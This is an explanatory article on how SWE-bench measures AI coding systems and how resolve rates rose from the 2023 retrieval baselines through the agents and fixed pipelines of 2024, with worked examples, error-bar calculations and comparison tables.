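# The rise of SWE-bench solve rates from 2023 to 2026

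## What a resolve rate measures and how it is computed

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software, with a fixed set of problems and automatic marking. Each problem is a real fault or missing feature that someone reported in an open-source Python project, and the AI system has to change the project's code to resolve it. The resolve rate is the percentage of problems that a system resolves. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported a best resolve rate of 1.96%, from Anthropic's language model Claude 2. By September 2026 the best published rate was 97%, on a smaller and cleaner selection of the same problems.

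### Issues, pull requests, patches and tests

The projects in SWE-bench keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A repository holds one project's files and the history of every change to them. Someone who finds a bug reports it in an issue, which has a title and a description, often with a few lines of code that reproduce the bug.

Someone who has a fix opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this as a proposal to merge code changes, which other people can discuss line by line and run automatic checks on. If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the project. The change is written as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add to and remove from each file.

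A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of a project's code and compares the result with what the programmer expected. For a function that adds 20% tax to a price, a test might put in 100 and require 120 back. The test either passes or fails, so nobody has to judge the result. Large projects accumulate thousands of these tests, and contributors who fix a fault usually add a test that would have caught it. SWE-bench depends on that habit because it uses the contributors' tests to grade attempted fixes.

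### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 repositories from the most downloaded Python packages because they reasoned that popular projects have better documentation and tests. This first filter gave them 93,139 pull requests.

The second filter kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates.

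For the third filter, the researchers ran each candidate's code. They installed the project as it stood just before the fix, added the new tests from the pull request, and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They threw out projects that would not install, and candidates whose tests broke on a name introduced by the fix, since no outsider could guess what the original programmer had called a new function. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of them, and the smaller web framework Flask supplies 11.

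The two test runs also sort the tests into two groups, both used to score later patches. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they check whether a patch solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch breaks anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The average task has a 195-word issue and a codebase of 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The gold patch, the human fix that the project accepted, changes an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files. A few very large fixes raise that average (the largest changes 5,888 lines), and the median gold patch changes about 15 lines inside a single function. A good part of the difficulty is therefore finding which few lines to change in a large codebase.

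These filters make the sample unrepresentative of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that requiring a merged pull request with new tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. Designing a system or working out what a client wants rarely produces an issue and a test that fails before the change and passes after it.

The AI system receives the issue text and the complete repository as it stood before the fix, but not the gold patch or the new tests. Jimenez and colleagues also collected comments made before the repair began, which may contain hints, but did not use them in their experiments.

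### One task from start to verdict

The task django__django-11451 is named after the repository and the number of the pull request that fixed the problem. It concerns the code that checks logins.

A website built with Django can accept several kinds of login, which Django tries in turn. The standard one looks up a username in the database and checks the password. Augustin (2019) reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that this code also ran when a visitor logged in by another method and it received no username or password. It searched the database for a user with no name, which cannot exist, and then ran the password hasher, a slow calculation that scrambles a password for safe storage. Django deliberately runs the hasher even for unknown users, so that an attacker cannot learn from the response time whether an account exists, but this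 was unnecessary when there was no username to check.

Augustin filed the report on 8 June 2019, and Django's maintainers merged the fix two days later. The gold patch adds two lines:

```
+        if username is None or password is None:
+            return
```

These lines make the code stop at this point if either the username or the password is missing. Augustin had already proposed exactly these lines in the bug report, so an AI system working on this task can read the answer in the task description. Brand and Denain do not consider this a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. The fix has also been public for years, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a transcript in which GPT-5.2 reproduces it from memory.

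Suppose a system has read the issue, searched the code and submitted a patch. The marking program then does the following:

1. It resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs Django with the right version of Python.
2. It applies the hidden test patch, which adds the new tests.
3. It applies the system's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the program tries to repair its formatting and applies it once more. A second failure means a score of zero.
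4. It runs the tests and checks the result of every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test on the task's list. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed.

Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release, contains the test that belongs to this fix. The test tries to log in with no details, with only a username and with only a password. It passes only if none of these attempts queries the database or runs the hasher. The test runs three times because three groups of tests share its code, each with a different type of user account.

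A nearly correct patch can still fail this task. The issue's title mentions only a missing username, but a patch that checks only for that still queries the database when a visitor gives a username without a password, so the new test fails. A patch can also put the two correct lines too early in the code. Some sites identify users by email address, and Django copies the address into the username variable just before the point where the gold patch adds its lines. If the lines come before that step, the new test passes, but Django rejects everyone who logs in by email. Another test in the same file checks that kind of login and would fail.

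Both of these patches score zero, the same as an empty file. Jimenez and colleagues name the grades in between (a patch that solves the issue but breaks something else is "Breaking Resolved") and use them to study how models fail, but these grades don't affect the score. Style doesn't affect it either. A clumsy patch that looks nothing like the gold patch gets full credit if it passes every test on the list.

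### The resolve rate and its sampling error

Each task therefore yields a 1 or a 0, and the resolve rate is the average over all tasks, written as a percentage:

resolve rate = 100 × (tasks resolved ÷ tasks attempted)

Claude 2 resolved 45 of 2,294 tasks, or 1.96%. On a set of 500 tasks, each additional success adds 0.2 percentage points, and 97% means 485 successes. Unless a developer states otherwise, the natural reading of such a figure is a single-attempt score, where the model submits one patch per task and not the best of several.

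The count is exact, so it may seem odd to attach a margin of error to it. But hardly anyone cares about those particular 500 bugs. They care how a system would do on bugs of that kind, and a different draw of 500 would have given a somewhat different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If *p* is the share of tasks resolved and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error is

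SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. (That this multiplier matches Claude 2's score is a coincidence.)

For 500 tasks and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives an interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. At 97%, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the interval runs from 95.5% to 98.5%. The error shrinks because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For Claude 2 on the full 2,294 tasks, the standard error was 0.3 points.

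These figures are probably too small, because the formula is valid only for independent tasks, and tasks from the same repository are not independent. According to Brand and Denain, Django accounts for nearly half of the 500 tasks in the Verified subset, so a system that works well on Django code has an advantage on all of those. Success varies by project. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, it resolved 16% of the tasks from the Requests library and none of those from Flask. Miller recommends a correction for questions that come in groups, which tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. The factor may be different here, but 1.8 points is better read as a minimum.

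Comparing two systems combines the errors of both scores. If each scores around 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly 5 points or more. Miller recommends comparing the systems task by task instead, because they tend to fail on the same tasks and much of the noise cancels. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed drops to about 3.5 points. However, this calculation requires the result on every task, which a headline percentage does not include.

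Part of this noise comes from the systems themselves. A language model picks its words partly at random, and one early difference can lead it to explore the code differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and surrounding software ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even with the models' randomness setting at zero, because the software that runs a model also introduces small variations.

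For a single run, Miller's formula already includes run-to-run variation, so adding it again would be a mistake. Devstral 2, one of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points at that score. Variance is the square of these figures, so run-to-run variation makes up about a quarter of the total. Averaging repeated runs can remove that quarter, but the rest comes from the choice of tasks and would shrink only with more tasks.

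### Three test sets under one name

People report SWE-bench scores on three sets of tasks. The full set is the original 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories. Lite is a sample of 300 tasks from 11 of those repositories. Under the selection rules on the SWE-bench website, each Lite task must have an issue of at least 40 words without images or outside links, a gold patch that edits a single file in at most three places, and no tests that check error messages. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after software developers had screened the originals for vague issues and unfair tests.

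The same system can get quite different scores on the full set and on Lite. All six models that Jimenez and colleagues ran on both did better on Lite, and GPT-4 Turbo's rate doubled, from 1.3% to 2.7%. The models solved so few tasks that any one model's improvement could be luck, but all six improved. According to OpenAI, the top score as of 5 August 2024 was 20% on the full set and 43% on Lite, so a chart of "the best SWE-bench score" for that week could have shown either number.

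A chart that rises from 2% in 2023 to 97% in 2026 starts on the full set and ends on Verified, so some of the rise comes from switching to tasks that are easier or fairer. The switch cannot account for most of a rise that large, but it distorts the slope where one set replaces the other. A like-for-like comparison has to use a single set, and scores on Verified go back only to August 2024.

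## The retrieval baselines of October 2023

The first published score, 1.96%, came from a simple method called retrieval-augmented generation. Claude 2's prompt could hold at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few for a typical codebase in the benchmark, so Jimenez and colleagues had to choose a few files for each task before the model started. They picked the files with a keyword search, put them in the prompt with the issue, and asked for a patch.

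### From issue text to patch

The search used BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents against a query. Here the query is the issue text and the documents are the files in the repository. Each word *w* of the issue adds something to a file's score:

score = Σ IDF(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*/*A*))

In this formula, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the file, *L* is the file's length and *A* is the average length of all files. The constants *k* and *b* are typically around 1.5 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. If *n* of the repository's *N* files contain it, then

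IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

In a repository of 3,000 files, a word that occurs in three of them has a weight of 6.75, compared with 0.69 for a word that occurs in half of them. Each further occurrence of a word within a file adds less to the file's score. With *k* at 1.5 and a file of average length, ten occurrences count 2.2 times as much as one, and the multiple never exceeds 2.5. The length term lowers the scores of long files, which contain more of every word.

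For the Django login bug, the class name ModelBackend is therefore a much better clue than a common word like "query". BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so a bug report that describes a symptom without naming any code gives the search little to match. Jimenez and colleagues added each file's path to its text, which helps when an issue mentions a filename. They rejected neural search, which compares meanings, because the files were very long and the queries were in ordinary English.

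The program then put the highest-ranked files into the prompt, up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. The prompt also contained short instructions, the issue and an example patch to show the format. The model wrote one patch, always choosing the most probable next token, which went straight to the marking program. The model could not open another file, search again or run the code to see whether the fix worked.

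### The scores

Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of SWE-Llama, a model they trained. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the same method for two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | Resolve rate | Tasks resolved | Patches that fitted the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 87 of 2,294 | not reported |
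| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 45 of 2,294 | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 30 of 2,294 | not reported |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 16 of 2,294 | 54% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 16 of 2,294 | 52% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 4 of 2,294 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0 of 574 | 15% |

To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks, and it resolved none of the 574. A model with a true solve rate of 0.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result, so the zero doesn't rule out a low but nonzero rate. Claude 2 resolved 13 of the same tasks, so GPT-4 was probably worse at this exercise, though its trouble with the patch format must account for some of the gap.

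Claude 3 Opus nearly doubled Claude 2's score with the same method. It solved 42 more tasks, a difference too large to explain by chance but still less than two percentage points. Changing the method had a much larger effect on GPT-4 Turbo. Yang and colleagues raised its score from 1.3% to 12.5% by running it as an agent that searched the code itself.

### What the search missed

Jimenez and colleagues measured the search by checking whether it had found the files that the gold patch edits. The table compares the search's success with the resolve rates at each prompt limit.

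| Prompt limit (tokens) | At least one right file | All right files | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 35% | 26% | 1.96% | 0.70% |
| 27,000 | 51% | 40% | 1.87% | 0.48% |
| 50,000 | 58% | 46% | 1.22% | 0.00% |

With 27,000-token prompts, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half the tasks. With 13,000-token prompts, which gave Claude 2 its best score, it found none in 65% of tasks. A model has little chance of repairing a file it never receives, so these failed searches kept every score in the first table low.

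Scores fell as prompts grew, even though larger prompts contained the right files more often. Claude 2's drop from 45 resolved tasks to 43 is small enough to be chance. Its further drop to 28 is near the limit of what chance could produce, but both SWE-Llama models also declined at each step and ended at zero, which makes a real effect more likely. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble locating the faulty code among so much irrelevant code.

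*SWE-Tester* (2026) later measured how much irrelevant code BM25, a keyword search method, retrieves on a related benchmark in which models write tests that reproduce reported bugs. Taking only the top-ranked file found 44% of the relevant source files. Taking the top 30 found 88%, but only 3.4% of the retrieved files were relevant.

Poor search cannot explain most of the failures. The 13,000-token prompt contained all the right files in about 600 tasks. Claude 2 resolved only 45 tasks overall, so it must have failed on more than 90% of those 600.

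### Patches that did not fit

Many attempts failed before any test ran because the patch could not be applied to the code. A patch has to quote some unchanged lines around each edit, and these must match the file. It also needs a header such as `@@ -231,6 +231,9 @@`, which means six lines starting at line 231 become nine. A model writes from left to right, so it has to give these line counts before writing the lines.

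Claude 2 produced 2,281 patches in its best run. The marking program could apply 988 of them, covering 43% of all tasks, but it first had to automatically repair the formatting of 302. GPT-4 did much worse, with 85 usable patches, 59 of which needed repair.

Of the Claude 2 patches that applied, 4.6% resolved their task. If the rejected patches had succeeded at the same rate, perfect formatting would have raised Claude 2's score from 1.96% to about 4.5%, still leaving more than 95% of tasks unresolved.

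The researchers also asked for a complete new version of each file instead of a patch. With the right files supplied, this lowered Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 2.2%. The score also fell on the shorter half of the tasks, from 7.8% to 3.9%, so long files do not fully explain the drop.

Formatting patches correctly has remained a problem for some models. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making existing code run faster, supplied files in the same two ways. When the prompt contained the right files, 95% of GPT-5.2's patches could be applied to the code, compared with 30% of Kimi K2.5's.

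### Supplying the right code

Jimenez and colleagues ran a version without the search step to separate search from repair. In this "oracle" retrieval, the prompt contains exactly the files that the gold patch edits, excluding test files. This setup is unrealistic because a programmer does not know in advance which files need to change.

Claude 2's score more than doubled, from 1.96% (45 tasks) to 4.8% (110 tasks), when the prompt contained the right files, but about 95% of the tasks remained unresolved.

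The researchers then cut those files down to the lines that the gold patch changes and 15 lines on either side, which nearly reveals the bug's location. Claude 2 reached 5.9%, or 136 tasks. GPT-4 reached 3.4%, compared with 1.7% on its quarter of the tasks when it had the complete files.

These scores should have been far higher if finding the code had been the main obstacle. In at least 94% of tasks, Claude 2 could not work out the right change or write it correctly. The experiment does not perfectly isolate repair, because a fix sometimes depends on code in other files or in the parts that the researchers cut. But most gold patches are short, and missing context seems unlikely to explain more than a minority of the failures.

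In one of its failures, Claude 2 had been given the right file to edit. Astropy, an astronomy library, reads a type of data file whose commands may be uppercase or lowercase, but its code accepted only uppercase. A user reported that a file containing `read serr 1 2` caused a crash. Claude 2 found the search pattern containing `READ` and `ERR` and changed it to lowercase, so files with uppercase commands, which had worked before, no longer matched. The gold patch makes the comparison ignore case. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and broke existing ones, so running the existing tests would have exposed the mistake.

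This sort of failure was common. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's applied patches by their test results, again with the right files supplied. Of these, 907 (84%) passed none of the fail-to-pass tests, and 436 of those 907 also broke something that had worked. Only 61 patches were partial successes, so all-or-nothing marking does not explain the low scores. Counting all 61 as resolved would have raised the 4.8% to about 7.5%.

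Claude 2's patches also tended to make smaller changes than the human fixes. Those that could be applied to the code added 4.2 lines on average, while the human-written gold patches for the same tasks added 12.

The baseline scores partly reflect how the researchers prompted the models. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as much of the repository as would fit in a two-million-token prompt, with no tools for exploring it. On Verified, changes to the prompt alone raised the score from 9% to 32%. The most effective changes were asking the model to repeat the relevant code before fixing it and to reason in steps. Generating eight patches and using tests to help choose one raised the score to 38%, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50.8%. These results can't fairly be compared directly with Claude 2's 4.8%, because they are not single-attempt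 scores and the tasks are easier. But they show that a capable model can fix many of these bugs without exploring the code step by step.

Smaller models still struggle with the 2023 format. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000-token prompts that included all the right files for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% and GPT-5-nano resolved none, although GPT-5-nano resolved 31% when it worked as an agent. The failed patches had familiar faults, such as wrong line numbers and edits to files that did not exist.

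### SWE-Llama

Jimenez and colleagues also wanted to test a model that anyone could download. Few such models could handle prompts this long in 2023, and the best candidate, Meta's CodeLlama, mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code. So they trained two versions of CodeLlama, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on issues and their fixes from 37 other Python projects. They collected 19,000 examples and used about 10,000 after dropping the longest. Training the larger version took 47 hours on eight graphics processors.

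SWE-Llama learned the patch format well from its training, and more of its patches could be applied to the code than Claude 2's. When given the right files, the larger SWE-Llama model resolved 4.0% of tasks, close to Claude 2's 4.8%. The two models succeeded on rather different tasks, with Claude 2 resolving only 42% of those that SWE-Llama did.

With BM25, however, both versions of SWE-Llama fell to 0.7%. Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training examples, in which every file in the prompt needed editing. A keyword search like BM25 also returns many files that need no changes.

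### Tasks from before and after 2023

All 12 projects are public, so a model's training data might include later versions of their code, with the bugs already fixed. If models were copying remembered fixes, they should do worse on recent tasks. Jimenez and colleagues therefore compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones, using the runs in which models were given the right files.

Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.2% of the newer ones. The larger SWE-Llama went from 4.0% to 3.9%, while ChatGPT-3.5 and the smaller SWE-Llama did slightly better on the newer tasks. Only GPT-4 dropped noticeably, from 2.0% to zero. The SWE-bench paper called these results promising because they suggested that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing later versions of the code they had seen in training.

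The samples were too small to support much confidence. The breakdown by year lists only 244 tasks from 2023, of which Claude 2 resolved 11. The 95% interval for the difference between its two scores runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 3.3, so the check could have missed a loss of two thirds of its score. GPT-4's drop is no more conclusive, because the model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmark, which contained just 61 tasks from 2023. At its earlier rate, it would have resolved about one of them, with a 30% chance of resolving none. The comparison also covered only models that could solve very little, and clear evidence of memorised fixes came only with later models.

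## The first agents and fixed pipelines of 2024

By 5 August 2024 the best score on the full set had reached 20%, about ten times Claude 2's 1.96%. Newer models helped, but most of the gain came from letting a model do more before it submitted a patch. The retrieval method had allowed one prompt and one answer. In 2024 developers began to run language models as agents, which work in a loop. The model writes a command, a program called a scaffold runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model writes its next command. The scaffold also supplies the model's prompts, tools and limits.

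### One bug in thirteen commands

Yang and colleagues built an early agent, SWE-agent, and published several of its runs in full. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo fixed a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint can warn programmers about comments that begin with a tag of their choice, such as TODO. A user had set the tags to `YES` and `???`, and Pylint reported the comment `YES: yes` but ignored `???: no`.

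The model received the issue, a description of the available commands and some general advice, including a tip to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. The run went like this:

1. The model created a file containing the two comments and ran Pylint on it. Only one warning appeared, which confirmed the bug.
2. It searched the repository for `--notes`, the option that sets the tags. The search tool treated the dashes as the start of an option of its own and returned an error. The model repeated exactly the same command, got the same error, and then searched for `notes`. That gave 24 matches, nine of them in a file called `misc.py`.
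3. It opened `misc.py`, scrolled down and found the lines that build the pattern for recognising tags.
4. It edited two of those lines. The old pattern required a tag to end at a word boundary, a point where a letter or digit meets some other character, and there is no such boundary between a question mark and a colon. The new pattern requires only that the next character is not a letter or digit.
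5. It ran Pylint on its test file again, and both warnings appeared.
6. It deleted the test file and submitted. The scaffold then produced the patch from the changes in the repository.

The agent's patch passed the hidden tests. It differs slightly from the gold patch, which accepts a tag only before a colon, a space or the end of the line. Yang and colleagues warn that the agent's version might have side effects that the tests miss. But for ordinary tags, the agent's pattern behaves just as the old one did, while the gold patch would stop reporting a comment like "TODO, fix this".

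The loop removed several obstacles from 2023. A bad search wasted one command instead of ruining the whole task. The model never had to write a patch header or count lines, and it could check whether its fix worked. However, it did not run Pylint's own tests, so it would have missed anything else the change broke.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 tasks on the full set. In 156 of them, its first three commands created a file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and ran the script. From about the fifth command onwards, successful runs mostly alternated between editing code and running it. The median successful run took 12 commands.

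### SWE-agent's interface

An agent can work with only a Linux shell, the text command line programmers use, but Yang and colleagues noticed that models often struggled with it. Printing a long file fills the prompt with irrelevant code, and changing a few lines with the standard tools takes a fiddly command that gives no output when it succeeds. So they wrote a small set of commands for the model and adjusted them based on its failures on practice tasks.

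The file viewer displays 100 lines at a time with line numbers. The edit command replaces a range of those lines and displays the result. The scaffold checks each edit with a linter, a program that detects errors such as bad indentation or undefined names. If an edit introduces an error, the scaffold undoes the edit and gives the model the error message, the rejected version and the original code. The search commands return a short list of matches, or only a request for a narrower search if there are more than 50. To save space, the scaffold keeps only the last five outputs in full and replaces each older one with a single line.

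The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks.

| Version | Resolve rate on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer displays 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer displays the whole file | 12.7% |
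| Search displays matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Most surprisingly, having the model step through search matches one by one, as in most text editors, worked worse than giving it no special search tool. The model tended to look at every match until it ran out of budget or room in its prompt.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the complete version six times, and it resolved between 52 and 56 tasks per run, but not always the same ones. Two runs together solved 23.9% of tasks on average, compared with 17.9% for one. Each run therefore solved about 18 tasks that the other missed, so two identical versions could easily differ by 2 percentage points and occasionally by 4. Losses of less than 4 points, including the 3 points for the syntax check, are therefore uncertain. The larger losses,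 for the edit command, the search display and the whole-file viewer, are probably real.

The paper's summary reports that SWE-agent beat a plain shell agent by 10.7 points, but that shell agent had no worked example in its prompt and scored 7.3%. When both agents had an example, the gap was 7 points. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 8 Lite tasks (2.7%) with retrieval, 33 with the shell agent and 54 with SWE-agent, so switching from retrieval to an agent loop contributed slightly more than SWE-agent's interface did.

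SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in the full set, or 12.47%. Claude 3 Opus resolved 10.46% in the same scaffold, up from 3.79% with retrieval, although Yang and colleagues had designed the commands around GPT-4 Turbo. A solved task cost $1.59 on average with GPT-4 Turbo, about 12 times as much as a retrieval attempt.

The researchers stopped each run at $4, but a higher limit would probably not have produced many more solutions, since 93% of the successful runs finished before reaching it. Solved tasks took a median of 12 commands and $1.21, while failed ones averaged 21 commands and $2.52. If the first idea was wrong, the model usually kept making small edits to it instead of looking elsewhere.

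Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful Lite runs by cause of failure. It attributed 52% to a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and 23% to a series of rejected edits from which the model never recovered. The labels are rough, since the researchers checked them against only 15 hand-labelled runs, and 13 matched. But they fit the 2023 experiments, in which models given the right files in the prompt still failed on most tasks.

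### Devin and what outsiders could check

Two months before the SWE-agent paper, the company Cognition announced Devin, a commercial agent that could use a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* gave its resolve rate as 13.86%. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) later explained that Devin was tested on 570 tasks, a random quarter of the full set, and resolved 79 of them with a limit of 45 minutes per task.

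Devin's lead over SWE-agent, which scored 12.47%, is well within sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for Devin's 79 successes in 570 tasks runs from 11.0% to 16.7%. SWE-agent's interval, based on four times as many tasks, runs from 11.1% to 13.8%.

An agent with a web browser could look up the human fix. To prevent this, Cognition deleted all later commits from Devin's copy of each repository and removed the link to GitHub. Its staff also read the successful runs to make sure Devin had not found the answer online, and they restored the test files after each run in case Devin had changed them.

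Cognition published its grading program and Devin's patches, so anyone could rerun the tests and confirm the 79 successes. Outsiders could not examine Devin itself, and the report does not name the models inside it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain over Claude 2 came from the agent and how much from a newer model. Outsiders also could not verify Cognition's check on web browsing.

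SWE-agent was easier to check because its code was public and anyone could pay to use its models. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CodeR*, reran the tests on SWE-agent's published patches for SWE-bench Lite and counted 50 solved tasks, compared with 54 on the leaderboard. They had trouble installing two of the projects, so the difference probably reflects the test environment more than any error by Yang and colleagues. Their own system also solved three fewer tasks when they moved it to that environment.

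Cognition also reported an experiment that the SWE-agent paper did not include. It gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, and the success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 tasks. Some of the extra successes came on tasks whose tests check for details missing from the issue. Devin still failed about three quarters of the tasks, even though it could check its work against the tests used to score it.

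### Agents with less freedom

SWE-agent and Devin left almost every decision to the model. Other researchers got better results by taking some of those decisions away.

AutoCodeRover, from the National University of Singapore, replaced file browsing with searches that follow the structure of a program. The model requests the code of a class or function by name, and can then search for other names that appear in that code. Once it has enough context, a second agent writes the patch. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) report in *AutoCodeRover* that it resolved 19% of Lite, in about four minutes and for $0.43 per task. They also read the patches for the solved tasks and judged two thirds of them correct. SWE-agent's score was nearly the same, at 18%, but it cost much more to run.

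CodeR, which Chen and colleagues built mainly at Huawei, divides the work among five agents, all running GPT-4 Turbo. A manager reads the issue and picks one of several plans the researchers wrote in advance. In the standard plan, one agent writes a script that reproduces the bug, another locates the faulty code, a third edits it and a fourth runs the tests. Each agent has only the commands its job requires.

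The agent that locates the fault uses a technique much older than language models. It records which lines of code each test runs, on the reasoning that a faulty line should turn up in failing tests more than in passing ones. The Ochiai formula turns this into a score:

suspicion = *f* / √( *F* × (*f* + *p*) )

Here *F* is the number of failing tests, *f* is the number of failing tests that run the line, and *p* is the number of passing tests that run it. When the reproduction script is the only failing test, a line it runs scores 1 if no passing tests run that line and 0.1 if 99 do. Many lines have equal scores, so CodeR breaks ties by adding a small contribution from BM25, the keyword search used in the 2023 baselines. On the 104 Lite tasks where this was possible, the combination ranked a correct function first about 16% of the time, compared with 12% for BM25 alone and 7% for the test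 records alone.

CodeR resolved 85 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 28.3%, at a cost of $3.09 each. Chen and colleagues credit the plans, which spare the model from deciding each step as it goes. Without the plans and separate agents, CodeR resolved 5 tasks in a sample of 50, down from 11. The sample is small, and the simpler version also made about 40% fewer calls to the model, so the experiment does not isolate the value of planning. CodeR's lead over SWE-agent on all 300 tasks is too large to be chance, but any of the additions could explain it.

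### Agentless

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether an agent was necessary. Their system, which they published in July and revised in October, takes every task through the same three stages, and the model supplies the content of each step but never chooses the next one.

In the first stage, the model reads the names of all files and folders and picks the likely ones. A search that compares the meaning of the code with that of the issue finds more, and the program keeps three files. The model then receives an outline of these files, listing only class and function names, and chooses which parts to read in full. From those parts, it selects the places to edit. The program repeats this last step four times because the model does not always choose the same places.

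The second stage produces 40 candidate patches, ten for each set of places. The model quotes the code it is replacing and writes the replacement, so it does not have to count lines.

The third stage chooses one patch to submit. The program cannot use the hidden tests, so the model writes 40 scripts that try to reproduce the bug. The program discards any script that does not detect the bug in the original code and picks the most common of the rest. It runs the project's existing tests on all 40 patches and keeps those with the fewest failures. It then narrows these to the patches that pass the reproduction script, if any do, and submits the most common one.

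With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks (32.0%) at a cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 55 (18.3%) at $2.53 per task. Agentless scored highest among the open-source systems that Xia and colleagues compared. On the full set, OpenAI measured 16% for Agentless with GPT-4o, about half its Lite score.

The comparison with SWE-agent favours Agentless in one respect, because SWE-agent made a single attempt at each task while Agentless wrote 40 patches and chose among them. Across six runs, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo had solved 98 different tasks, compared with Agentless's 96, but it had no way to select the successful run for each task.

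The method of choosing among patches made a large difference. Submitting the most common patch without any tests solved 77 tasks. Filtering with the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction scripts raised it to 96. The scripts helped despite being unreliable. Agentless found a usable one for 213 tasks, but only 94 of these marked the gold patch as a correct fix. Choosing perfectly from the same candidates would have solved 126 tasks, or 42%.

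These results weaken the case for letting a 2024 model choose its own next step. Agentless kept several other features of agents, however, so the results do not show that those features were unnecessary. Like SWE-agent, it narrows its search from files to lines, uses a convenient edit format and runs code to check the result. The 2023 baseline, also a fixed sequence, did none of these things. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) similarly treats autonomy as optional, and counts Agentless as an AI software engineer even though it has no autonomy.

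Agents also kept an advantage on some tasks. Xia and colleagues sorted the issues by how much they reveal about the bug's location. Agentless roughly matched the best commercial agents when the issue contained a useful keyword or an error message, but fell behind when the issue gave no clue. A fixed search has only a few chances to find the right file, while an agent can use what it finds in one file to decide where to look next. Eight commercial systems had higher overall scores than Agentless, including MentatBot, which reached 38% with the same model, GPT-4o. Outsiders could learn little from these systems because their developers kept the code private and mostly published only the final patches.

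### One model, from 2.7% to 28.3%

OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval method to 28.3% with CodeR. Both scores are for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and two other methods scored in between.

| Method with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks resolved on Lite | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword retrieval, one answer | 8 of 300 | 2.7% |
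| Agent with a plain shell | 33 of 300 | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 54 of 300 | 18.0% |
| CodeR | 85 of 300 | 28.3% |

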